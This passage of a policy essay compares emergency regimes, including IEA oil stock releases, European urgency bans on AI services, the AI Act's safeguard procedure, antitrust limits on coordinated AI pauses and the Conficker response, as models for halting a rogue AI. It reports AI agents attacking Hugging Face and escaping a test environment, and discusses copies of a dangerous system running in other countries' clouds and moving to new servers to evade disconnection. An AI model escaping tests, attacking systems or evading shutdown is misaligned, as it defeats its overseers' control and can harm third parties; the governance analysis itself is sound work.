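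The protection covers oil sharing between countries only when the treaty requires it. The defence against claims for breach of contract applies only during an emergency that the president has declared because the treaty requires sharing, for renewable periods of 90 days. Since the treaty has never required sharing, no company has had occasion to use this defence. Congress extended the antitrust defence to agreed stock releases only in 1998, seven years after the first such release.

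The law was also temporary for many years. In 1990 it was due to expire at the end of September, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Congress renewed it just in time. Even with the law in force, American companies needed a letter of approval before giving the IEA confidential data, and getting it took eight days that August. The system is still in use. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) provided for American oil companies to attend an IEA meeting on emergency questions in Paris in June 2026.

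Competition law raises similar questions for AI developers that want to act together, but the contract defence may be just as relevant. In the example of countries A to D, cloud companies in B and C would have to cut off paying customers to disconnect the copies. They would probably do it faster if they knew those customers could not sue them.

### The shortages of 1979–81

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. By March 1979 the IEA expected its members to be short of about 2 million barrels a day, around 5% of their consumption, which was below the group trigger. The members agreed to reduce demand by that amount, but the agreement was not legally binding and set no target for individual countries. The IEA's history concedes that this made it hard to hold members to account.

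Oil prices doubled during 1979 and passed $40 a barrel on the spot market in 1980, after Iraq attacked Iran. Emergency sharing under the treaty depended on the size of the supply shortfall, but panic buying caused much of the damage, so a shortage too small to qualify could still do severe economic harm.

Sweden tested the rule for single countries in May 1979. It had lost more than 7% of its oil and formally requested activation, the only member to have done so by the mid-1990s. The board found too little support for activation and sent the matter back to the secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a harsh winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, technical problems and price controls. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased before a decision was needed.

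Price controls are a fair reason for doubt, since sellers are likely to go elsewhere when a country holds its fuel prices down. But members were also reluctant to use the scheme. In December 1980, ministers said one aim of their voluntary measures was to keep members out of situations that would justify activating the scheme for a single country.

The scheme might not have worked well anyway. In 1981 the US government's auditors, the GAO, reported errors in the data, misleading figures for emergency stocks and no comprehensive way of settling disputes over price. They also noted that in most disruptions the United States would have to divert some of its own imports to other members. A president would have found that hard to justify during a fuel shortage at home.

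### Releasing stocks by agreement

In 1984 the members adopted a looser procedure. When a serious disruption threatens, the board meets promptly, and members agree on how much oil to release from their stocks and what else to do. Every member is expected to contribute, but each government chooses how. Action therefore depended again on a political decision, which the 1974 treaty had tried to avoid. The procedure was originally meant mainly for losses below 7%, but in 1995 the members decided that they would normally try it first in larger crises too.

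IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective releases since 1974:

| Disruption | Decision | Delay | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 11 January 1991; in force from 17 January | Over 5 months | 2.5 million barrels a day, including 2 million from stocks |
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
| Libyan civil war, from February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 4 months | 60 million barrels |
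| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 days | About 63 million barrels |
| The same war | 1 April 2022 | 36 days | 120 million barrels |
| War in the Middle East, from 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 days | 400 million barrels |

The length of the delay varies far more than the procedure. After the invasion of Kuwait, the market lost 4.3 million barrels a day, but Saudi Arabia and other producers replaced most of it, and the IEA saw no physical shortage. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) accused the agency of "dawdling", called the 7% trigger arbitrary and doubted that members would really share their oil.

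The board used the time to write a standing authority for a single event. On 11 January 1991, four days before the UN deadline for Iraq to withdraw, it approved a plan that set the size of each country's contribution. If war broke out, the executive director, Helga Steeg, could activate the plan after consulting governments. She did so on 17 January, the day the bombing began. The board met 11 days later to review the decision, and ended the plan on 6 March, within a week of the ceasefire. Supplies turned out to be ample, and buyers took only about half the oil that the United States and Germany offered. Responding to this false alarm did little harm, because most of the unneeded oil stayed in storage.

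In 2026 IEA members quickly agreed to release emergency oil, but delivery was slow. On 6 March, with the Strait of Hormuz almost closed, the executive director, Fatih Birol, said there was "plenty of oil in the market" and no plan for a release, according to World Oil's *IEA sees no need yet to release emergency oil reserves*. Four days later Birol called an extraordinary meeting, and on 11 March all 32 members agreed to the largest release in the agency's history. IEA (2026) reported that exports through the strait had fallen to less than a tenth of their usual level. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait in 2025, so the release equalled 20 days of normal traffic.

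By mid-October members had delivered about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The large industrial countries of the G7 had agreed to speed up deliveries only after President Trump warned that he might ban exports of American diesel, as Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reported. JPMorgan analysts thought the agreement mostly brought forward oil that members had already promised in March.

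### Failure or backstop

The automatic rule may have failed because governments would not be bound by it. The crises of 1979–81 and 1990–91 cannot settle this, because the group's losses stayed below the 7% trigger. The events of 2026 are better evidence. IEA members consume roughly 45 million barrels a day, so losing a little over 3 million would meet the trigger, and Japan and South Korea alone normally receive about that much through Hormuz. The loss may well have been large enough, at least before members opened their stocks, but they chose to release oil by agreement instead. Under the 1995 policy, the secretariat must also take full account of such releases when it reports on whether a loss has reached the trigger, which makes it less likely to find that one has.

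On the other reading, the treaty worked as a backstop, because governments may agree more readily to give up some oil if the alternative is compulsory sharing. This could have mattered in 2026, but hardly in 2005 or 2011, when the shortages were far too small for anyone to fear the automatic rule. There is better evidence that the treaty helped by making members prepare. It gave the IEA the emergency reporting system that the agency activated a week after the invasion of Kuwait. It also obliged members to build the stocks that they later released, without which a unanimous vote in March 2026 would have produced very little oil.

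Governments were willing to agree in advance to hold oil stocks and report on them, but preferred to decide on each release when the time came. That preference makes sense, because releasing oil from storage is less of a burden on a country than rationing petrol or sending its imports abroad. The automatic rule covers the most burdensome measures, which are also the ones governments are most reluctant to leave to officials.

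Even this much was possible partly because oil is measurable and companies already counted it. The 16 countries that signed in 1974 were also mostly rich importers that feared the same producers, and any of them might be the target of the next embargo. That common interest has since weakened. The United States now exports more oil and fuel than it imports, and Trump threatened to keep American diesel at home.

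The small membership made agreement easier and did relatively little harm, because members could protect themselves with oil they already owned. A similar group for AI would have more trouble with outsiders. If country C had not joined, its copy of the dangerous system would still be running even if the members disconnected every copy on their own territory.

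## European regulators: temporary bans on AI services, reviewed later

European regulators have used their emergency powers several times, whereas nobody has ever activated the IEA's automatic oil-sharing scheme. Under the European Union's data protection law, a national regulator can restrict a service in its own country without asking the others. A common body can then extend the restriction to all of Europe or let it lapse.

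### Article 66

For a company that operates across borders, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally puts one national regulator in charge, the one in the country where the company has its European headquarters. For Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, this lead regulator is Ireland's. Other regulators can object to the lead regulator's draft decisions, and unresolved disputes go to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national regulators. A case can take years.

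Article 66 lets a regulator bypass this in exceptional circumstances, when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It may then adopt provisional measures immediately, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. It must promptly give its reasons to the other regulators, the board and the European Commission, the EU's executive. If it believes that final measures are urgent too, it can ask the board for a binding decision. The board then has two weeks to decide by simple majority, as *Article 66 urgency procedure* explains, whereas an ordinary dispute initially requires a two-thirds majority.

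The regulator therefore has standing authority with a loose trigger and a strict sunset clause. WHO's director-general can extend temporary recommendations without anyone's consent, but a European regulator needs the board's support to make a measure last longer or apply more widely, and the measure ends if the board does nothing.

### Norway and Meta, 2023

Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). Meta was tracking what people did on Facebook and Instagram to choose which advertisements to show them. It first claimed that its contract with users allowed this, and later that it had a "legitimate interest" in doing so. In July 2023, Norway's regulator used the urgency procedure. *Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Barczentewicz, 2023) describes this procedure as an exception to Ireland's usual control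 of the case.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Norway orders a three-month ban on Meta's behavioural advertising |
| August | Norway starts fining Meta 1 million kroner (about $90,000) a day |
| 28 September | Norway asks the board for final measures covering the whole EEA |
| 27 October | The board gives Ireland two weeks to impose a ban |
| 3 November | Norway's order expires |
| 10 November | Ireland adopts the ban, which takes effect a week later |

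Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DPC notification to Meta on EDPB urgent binding decision* (2023) gives the date of Norway's request. The board took 29 days to answer, about twice the two weeks in the GDPR, because it starts counting only when it considers the file complete. Ireland's order came 17 weeks after Norway's, which had expired a week earlier, so for a short period no ban was in force anywhere. Norway caused part of the delay by asking the board for help almost eight weeks after its ban took effect, by which time it had beaten Meta in court, according to Global Relay.

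The EDPB (2023) pointed out that it had already ruled in December 2022 that a contract could not justify this kind of advertising. Ireland's regulator had also missed a deadline for answering Norway. Meta had been doing much the same thing for years, so the emergency was mostly due to the Irish regulator's delay. Rappler's *Facebook owner Meta faces EU ban on targeted advertising* reported Meta's complaint that the decision "unjustifiably ignores that careful and robust regulatory process".

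The ban covered about 250 million users, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook owner faces EU ban on targeted advertising, Norway says*. It ruled out only two legal justifications for behavioural advertising, so it did not end the practice. Meta had already announced that it would ask users for consent or sell them a subscription instead.

The EDPB does not always back the regulator that acts first. In 2021 the Hamburg regulator temporarily banned Facebook from using the data of WhatsApp users in Germany and asked the EDPB to order final measures. The EDPB refused and told the Irish regulator to investigate. It could not establish from the evidence whether Facebook had begun using the data in the ways Hamburg feared, and it found that new terms of service with much the same problems as the old ones did not in themselves make the case urgent. Hamburg's ban lapsed after three months.

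### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

| | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in Italy | Grok in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A data breach and doubts about the use of personal data | An unsatisfactory reply to the regulator | Sexualised images of real women and children |
| Speed | 10 days after the breach | 2 days after the first questions | Within about two weeks of widespread reports |
| Legal basis | Ordinary GDPR powers | Ordinary GDPR powers | National law |
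| Review | Italian courts | Italian courts | No common reviewer |
| Result | Service back in four weeks; later fine annulled | Order with no fixed end date | Service back in about three weeks or less |

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. OpenAI therefore had no lead regulator, and the Garante could use its ordinary power under Article 58 to restrict data processing. Because the Garante did not need Article 66, neither the three-month limit nor the board's review applied.

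OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The suspension worked as a bargaining tool because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and the Garante could tell it exactly what to change.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and was not open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. During the investigation, OpenAI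 had set up a European headquarters in Ireland, which gave it a lead regulator there.

The judgment concerned the fine, not the 2023 suspension. Three years after the suspension, the case had still produced no ruling on whether ChatGPT had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe. A court can protect a company from a regulator that exceeds its powers, but if the suspension was a mistake, this judgment came much too late to correct it.

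The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days. On 28 January 2025 it gave the two companies behind it 20 days to explain what data they collected and where they stored it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority requested DeepSeek to provide information* (2025). The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and restricted the service on 30 January, the day it received the reply.

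It is unclear how long that order lasts. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, calls it urgent, immediate and definitive, while datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* describes it as lasting until the Garante has finished investigating. Either way, it has no expiry date, so an urgent measure under the ordinary rules can last longer than one under the emergency rules. The order also concerns the companies' handling of Italian users' data, so it does not stop someone from running a copy of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, on their own computer.

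In January 2026 three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to "undress" photographs of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia followed, making them the first two countries to do so, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026), *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. The Philippines joined them within days. RSIS (2026) saw this as a regional pattern in which states that used to adopt technology rules late were now among the first to act.

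Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok in late January after X, the social network that includes it, agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would restore access "conditionally", according to SpaceDaily's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). It kept the right to block Grok again, and Marketing-Interactive reported that officials would keep checking whether the new safeguards worked.

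Each government judged for itself whether X had done enough. No common body could have told Indonesia that its block was excessive, or told its neighbours to block the service too. The three countries nevertheless got concessions from X about as quickly as Italy did from OpenAI. This suggests that a state with a large enough market may not need a common scheme to make a company change its product.

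### The AI Act's safeguard procedure

The EU's AI Act, a law on the safety of AI products and models, has its own version of acting first and reviewing later. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, it works like this:

1. A national authority with good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the operator to fix or withdraw it within a set period of no more than 15 working days.
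3. If the operator does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other states' authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

If a single national authority or the Commission objects to a national measure, the Commission must decide whether the measure is justified. *Article 81* of the EU AI Act gives it six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the measure is justified, every member state must act against the system. Otherwise, the state that imposed the measure must withdraw it. Article 80 lets authorities use the same procedure when a company wrongly classifies a high-risk system as lower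 risk and does not correct the problem.

Silence therefore counts as approval under the AI Act, as it does under the chemical weapons rule. But 31 governments must object to stop a chemical weapons inspection, while a single objection under the AI Act starts a review, though it cannot block the measure by itself.

The procedure is designed for faulty products. A national authority must indicate in its notice whether the problem is a prohibited practice, a high-risk system that fails its requirements, a flawed technical standard or a breach of transparency duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Most of the high-risk requirements do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The general start date remained 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

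| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Safeguard procedure; Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
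| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Moving the power to Brussels

The same law moved responsibility for the best-known chatbots under the AI Act from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Office exclusively responsible under the Act for most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT, DeepSeek's chatbot and Grok appear to fall into these categories.

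A national authority that suspects one of these services of breaking the Act can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office must reply without undue delay, but it has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can order a service off the market, but must first tell the national authorities concerned, who cannot veto the order. The Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the office's decisions. Italy can still use the GDPR against a chatbot that misuses personal data, but it can no longer use the AI Act's safeguard procedure against ChatGPT.

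This prevents 27 authorities from treating the same chatbot differently. It also means that one country can no longer try a ban while the others wait, and that a fast response depends on one office. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance.

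The Commission also has powers over the models themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. Although this is called a request, a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission may talk to the company first but does not have to. In practice it prefers to, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) calls such dialogues "a first tool of choice".

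These powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An association of small technology firms complained to Soares that Europe's response to the attack had been "silence". Having the powers earlier would probably have made little difference, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests. Withdrawing a model from the European market stops customers from using it, but the developer can still run it in its own data centre.

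### One regulator acting for everyone

Meta's complaint about Norway raises a wider worry that the most cautious regulator in Europe could set the rules for the whole continent. Suppose each of the 27 national authorities has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless AI system for a dangerous one. If they err independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one will act against the system, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Under the AI Act, the mistaken restriction then spreads unless somebody objects. If each of the other 26 authorities has a 10% chance of spotting the error and objecting, there is a 94% chance that at least one will do so. If each has only a 1% chance, that falls to 23%. A rule that treats silence as approval therefore depends on regulators paying attention to each other's notices.

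Article 66 guards against this better, because a measure ends unless the board votes to continue it. Norway could not vote on its own request, since EEA countries outside the EU have no vote on the board. Until the board decided, a mistake would have affected only Norway, which has just over 1% of the EEA's population. This resembles the first section's option of acting first and voting later, with the advantage that the first step covers only a small territory.

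The Norwegian case also shows the value of a reviewer whose decisions are binding. Ireland had not imposed the ban that Norway wanted, but it did so within the two weeks the board allowed. Ireland had a legal duty to carry out the decision, enforceable in the EU's courts, whereas African presidents could decline to deploy a force that had been approved. Meta also had a strong reason to comply, because leaving the shared market would have meant losing 250 million users.

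A market ban would not stop a rogue AI system, which has no customers to lose. If countries B, C and D in the earlier example were all EU members, D could ban the system from its own market within hours, but the copies would keep running on servers in B and C. To stop them, D would need a binding order to those two governments or their cloud companies, and in the Norwegian case such an order took 15 weeks.

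## AI companies acting together: joint pauses and competition law

AI companies can act faster than any regulator. In the example of countries A to D, the developer could warn its rivals within an hour, and the cloud companies in B and C could disconnect the copies the same day. But many of these companies are competitors, and competition law limits what competitors may agree to do. It gives them wide freedom to share a warning, but much less to make an agreement to slow AI development, which several company leaders seemed to favour in September 2026.

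### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, proposed that a dangerous test result at one developer should stop work at the others too. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the five steps of their scheme:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
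3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are reached.

Under the scheme, companies would give each other standing authority. A failed test can trigger it before any harm occurs, without a vote.

Because one failed test stops every developer, the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of developers. If five developers each test a new model that is safe, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, there is a 23% chance that all five stop unnecessarily. They would lose time and money, but the fourth step should expose the mistake.

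Ending a pause could be harder than starting one, because the pause has no end date and somebody has to judge whether the models have reached the thresholds. A developer whose models were too weak to count as similar would gain from a long pause, since it could keep working and catch up.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Felstead assesses how each would fare under American antitrust law:

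| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None |

### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning automatically, whatever the motive. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

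A contract between developers to pause development could count as a restriction of output. A company that pauses on its own avoids this problem because the offence requires an agreement. With a mutual auditor, the developers make no contract with each other, but if one fails a test, the rest still have to stop. Felstead thinks a court might apply the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and uses objective tests. A company that pauses because the law requires it does not break antitrust law.

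Voluntary pausing is the least reliable kind of pause, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on. A contract would give each developer some assurance that the others will stop too, but that assurance also makes the contract dangerous under competition law.

Good intentions may not protect a joint pause from antitrust law. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that this argument could not justify the ban. AI developers could try to argue that joint testing benefits competition by making their products better, but this would be harder to argue about an agreement to release nothing.

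Even a promise by one company can raise competition law concerns. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to accept its help, which might make the arrangement an illegal agreement between competitors.

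Other joint measures carry less risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and Felstead considers such testing, along with sharing incident reports, unlikely to raise serious concerns. The risk of jointly disconnecting a rogue system is in between. A customer cut off by several cloud companies might accuse them of an illegal boycott, so blocking specific servers for a limited time would be safer.

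### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a group of agents like OpenAI's but more capable might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and finally an understanding with authoritarian governments.

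Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax" and attacked the efforts to slow down in several social media posts, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

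Amodei acknowledged that the second step might break antitrust law. He wrote that the US government should mediate the companies' discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and the companies did not need a waiver.

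On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. They therefore object only to an agreement between rivals, and not to a pause that the government requires.

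The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Their complaint relies on the executives' public statements, and American courts do not treat companies as conspirators merely because they behave alike. A statement such as "Dario is right" is weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's remark about several weeks of private work may be more useful to the plaintiffs, although rivals can discuss safety without agreeing to slow down.

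OpenAI slowed down without any agreement. It paused part of its training and its work on its next model after the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Fortune reported a second pause in September, after agents escaped from a test environment again. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the other developers would have had to check whether their own models were similar enough to require a pause too.

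Antitrust officials were unsympathetic to Amodei's request. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any AI developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

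On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from experts, most of whom also opposed an exemption. Most would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and another thought the government should regulate AI before release instead of relying on developers.

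In much of this dispute, the two sides were talking about different activities. Altman and Lehane were probably right that companies can discuss safety without a waiver. In 2014 the antitrust agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and a warning about a rogue agent would be similar. But Mondaq notes that this statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei had good reason to think that this kind of coordination needed the government's help.

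### Getting permission

Without an exemption from competition law, companies that agree to a joint pause may face a court ruling years later and owe triple damages if they lose. Three existing US legal instruments would reduce that risk.

| Instrument | What the government does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan | None against private lawsuits |
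| Notice of a joint research venture | The antitrust agencies receive a notice from the companies | Rule of reason; usually single damages |
| Section 708 agreement | The president or a delegated official sponsors an agreement, which the attorney general reviews | A defence against antitrust lawsuits and, in an emergency, some contract claims |

A business review letter is the simplest option. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Justice Department replies with its current enforcement intentions, which it can later change. A letter would have reassured the AI companies about Woodward's division, but it would not have stopped four subscribers from suing.

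The second instrument comes from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which Felstead thinks could cover joint tests and technical benchmarks. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so it would be little help with an agreement to delay releases.

The third, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, is the closest existing equivalent to a standing authority for companies. The president or a delegated official must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, a term the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials then draw up an agreement with the companies. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement get much the same protection as oil companies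 do when they share oil under the 1974 treaty.

This took months during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies took effect on 17 August, and the first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, followed in December. Business review letters were much faster. The Justice Department promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and on 4 April it cleared a joint effort by five medical distributors to supply protective equipment.

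Five months is too long to wait when a rogue system could spread in hours, but the government could sponsor an agreement before any emergency. The plan would list the triggers and the measures each company would take. Cloud companies could then disconnect a rogue system immediately and would have a legal defence if a customer sued. The same law could in principle cover a joint pause, but the president would have to find that the danger threatens national defence, which a president who calls the danger a hoax is unlikely to do.

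American permission would also not bind competition authorities in other countries. The European Commission can issue informal guidance, and in April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to a group of medicine makers. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore slightly overstates the problem in writing that companies had nobody in Europe to ask for such a waiver. Companies in several countries would still need separate assurances, and the slowest authority could delay the whole plan.

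### The Conficker worm

In 2009 companies in many countries acted together against Conficker, a self-spreading program, or worm, that had appeared late the previous year and infected millions of Windows computers. Each day every copy generated the same new list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creators could generate the list too, so they could take control of the infected machines by registering just one of the names.

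Security researchers had also worked out how to generate the list, and began registering the names first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes the response from the viewpoint of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. One small firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day for two versions of the worm at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for help with the fees.

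Six days later, ICANN met Microsoft, the FBI, other researchers and the registries, the companies that run domains such as .com and .org. The registries volunteered to block the worm's domain names. Blocking could conflict with their contracts with ICANN, so ICANN's managers agreed to consider treating the worm as a special case and to handle the necessary waivers. No government or international body had ordered any of this.

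The worm's creators responded within weeks. On 20 February Microsoft received reports of a new version that, from 1 April, would choose from more than 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains. Most of those top-level domains belonged to individual countries. ICANN and its partners contacted more than 100 registries, but some refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a day's delay matters when the list changes daily.

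If each of 110 registries independently had a 99% chance of blocking all its names on a given day, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 33%. The malware's authors would therefore have had at least one name to use on about two days out of three. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which made blocking even less effective.

Participants had mixed views of the result. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with members, though its authors worked independently, according to a message on the NANOG mailing list for network operators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* reports that nearly everyone interviewed thought the group had stopped the worm's creator from benefiting from it. iTnews'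 *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group's biggest failure was its inability to clean the infected machines. About seven million were still infected in October 2009.

Piscitello also criticized how the group had worked. It relied on volunteers and personal trust, and would have struggled with two such attacks at once. Some of ICANN's contact details for registries were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. Members received different information at different times, and nobody kept a formal record of who had done what, which made the later review harder. Piscitello wanted formal procedures to support the voluntary effort rather than replace it, because some people would not or could not join a formal body.

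One of the procedures that followed was the Expedited Registry Security Request, which lets a registry facing a present or imminent threat ask ICANN for a temporary waiver of a specific contract rule. The registry can use it to seek prior approval for planned action or retroactive endorsement of action already taken. It need not wait for an answer if waiting would be dangerous, but it then risks ICANN refusing the waiver. An unnamed security expert told Piscitello that "in the first example of breaking the rules, you're given some leeway", but that a second mistake would attract far more attention.

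The procedure covers only registries for generic domains such as .com, not those run by countries. It waives only ICANN's own contract rules and gives no protection in national courts.

Cloud companies could adopt a similar arrangement for AI. Their contracts could let them disconnect servers that appear on a shared emergency list, and an independent body could review each disconnection within days. But Conficker was an easier case in two ways. First, blocking unregistered domain names did almost no harm, and the registries checked their lists for names already in use. By contrast, disconnecting a server that runs a rogue AI could also shut down a hospital's booking system. Second, the worm's creators took weeks to adapt, while an AI system that detected the disconnections might move to new servers within minutes.

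### Who would gain, and who could check

The companies that fought Conficker had little to gain by exaggerating the threat, but leading AI developers might profit from a slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordination would let them do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That assurance can be a sensible response to a race in which each company is afraid to stop first, but cartels offer their members the same assurance.

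Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted rules to keep newcomers out and an exemption so they could stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too propose a way to organise safety talks.

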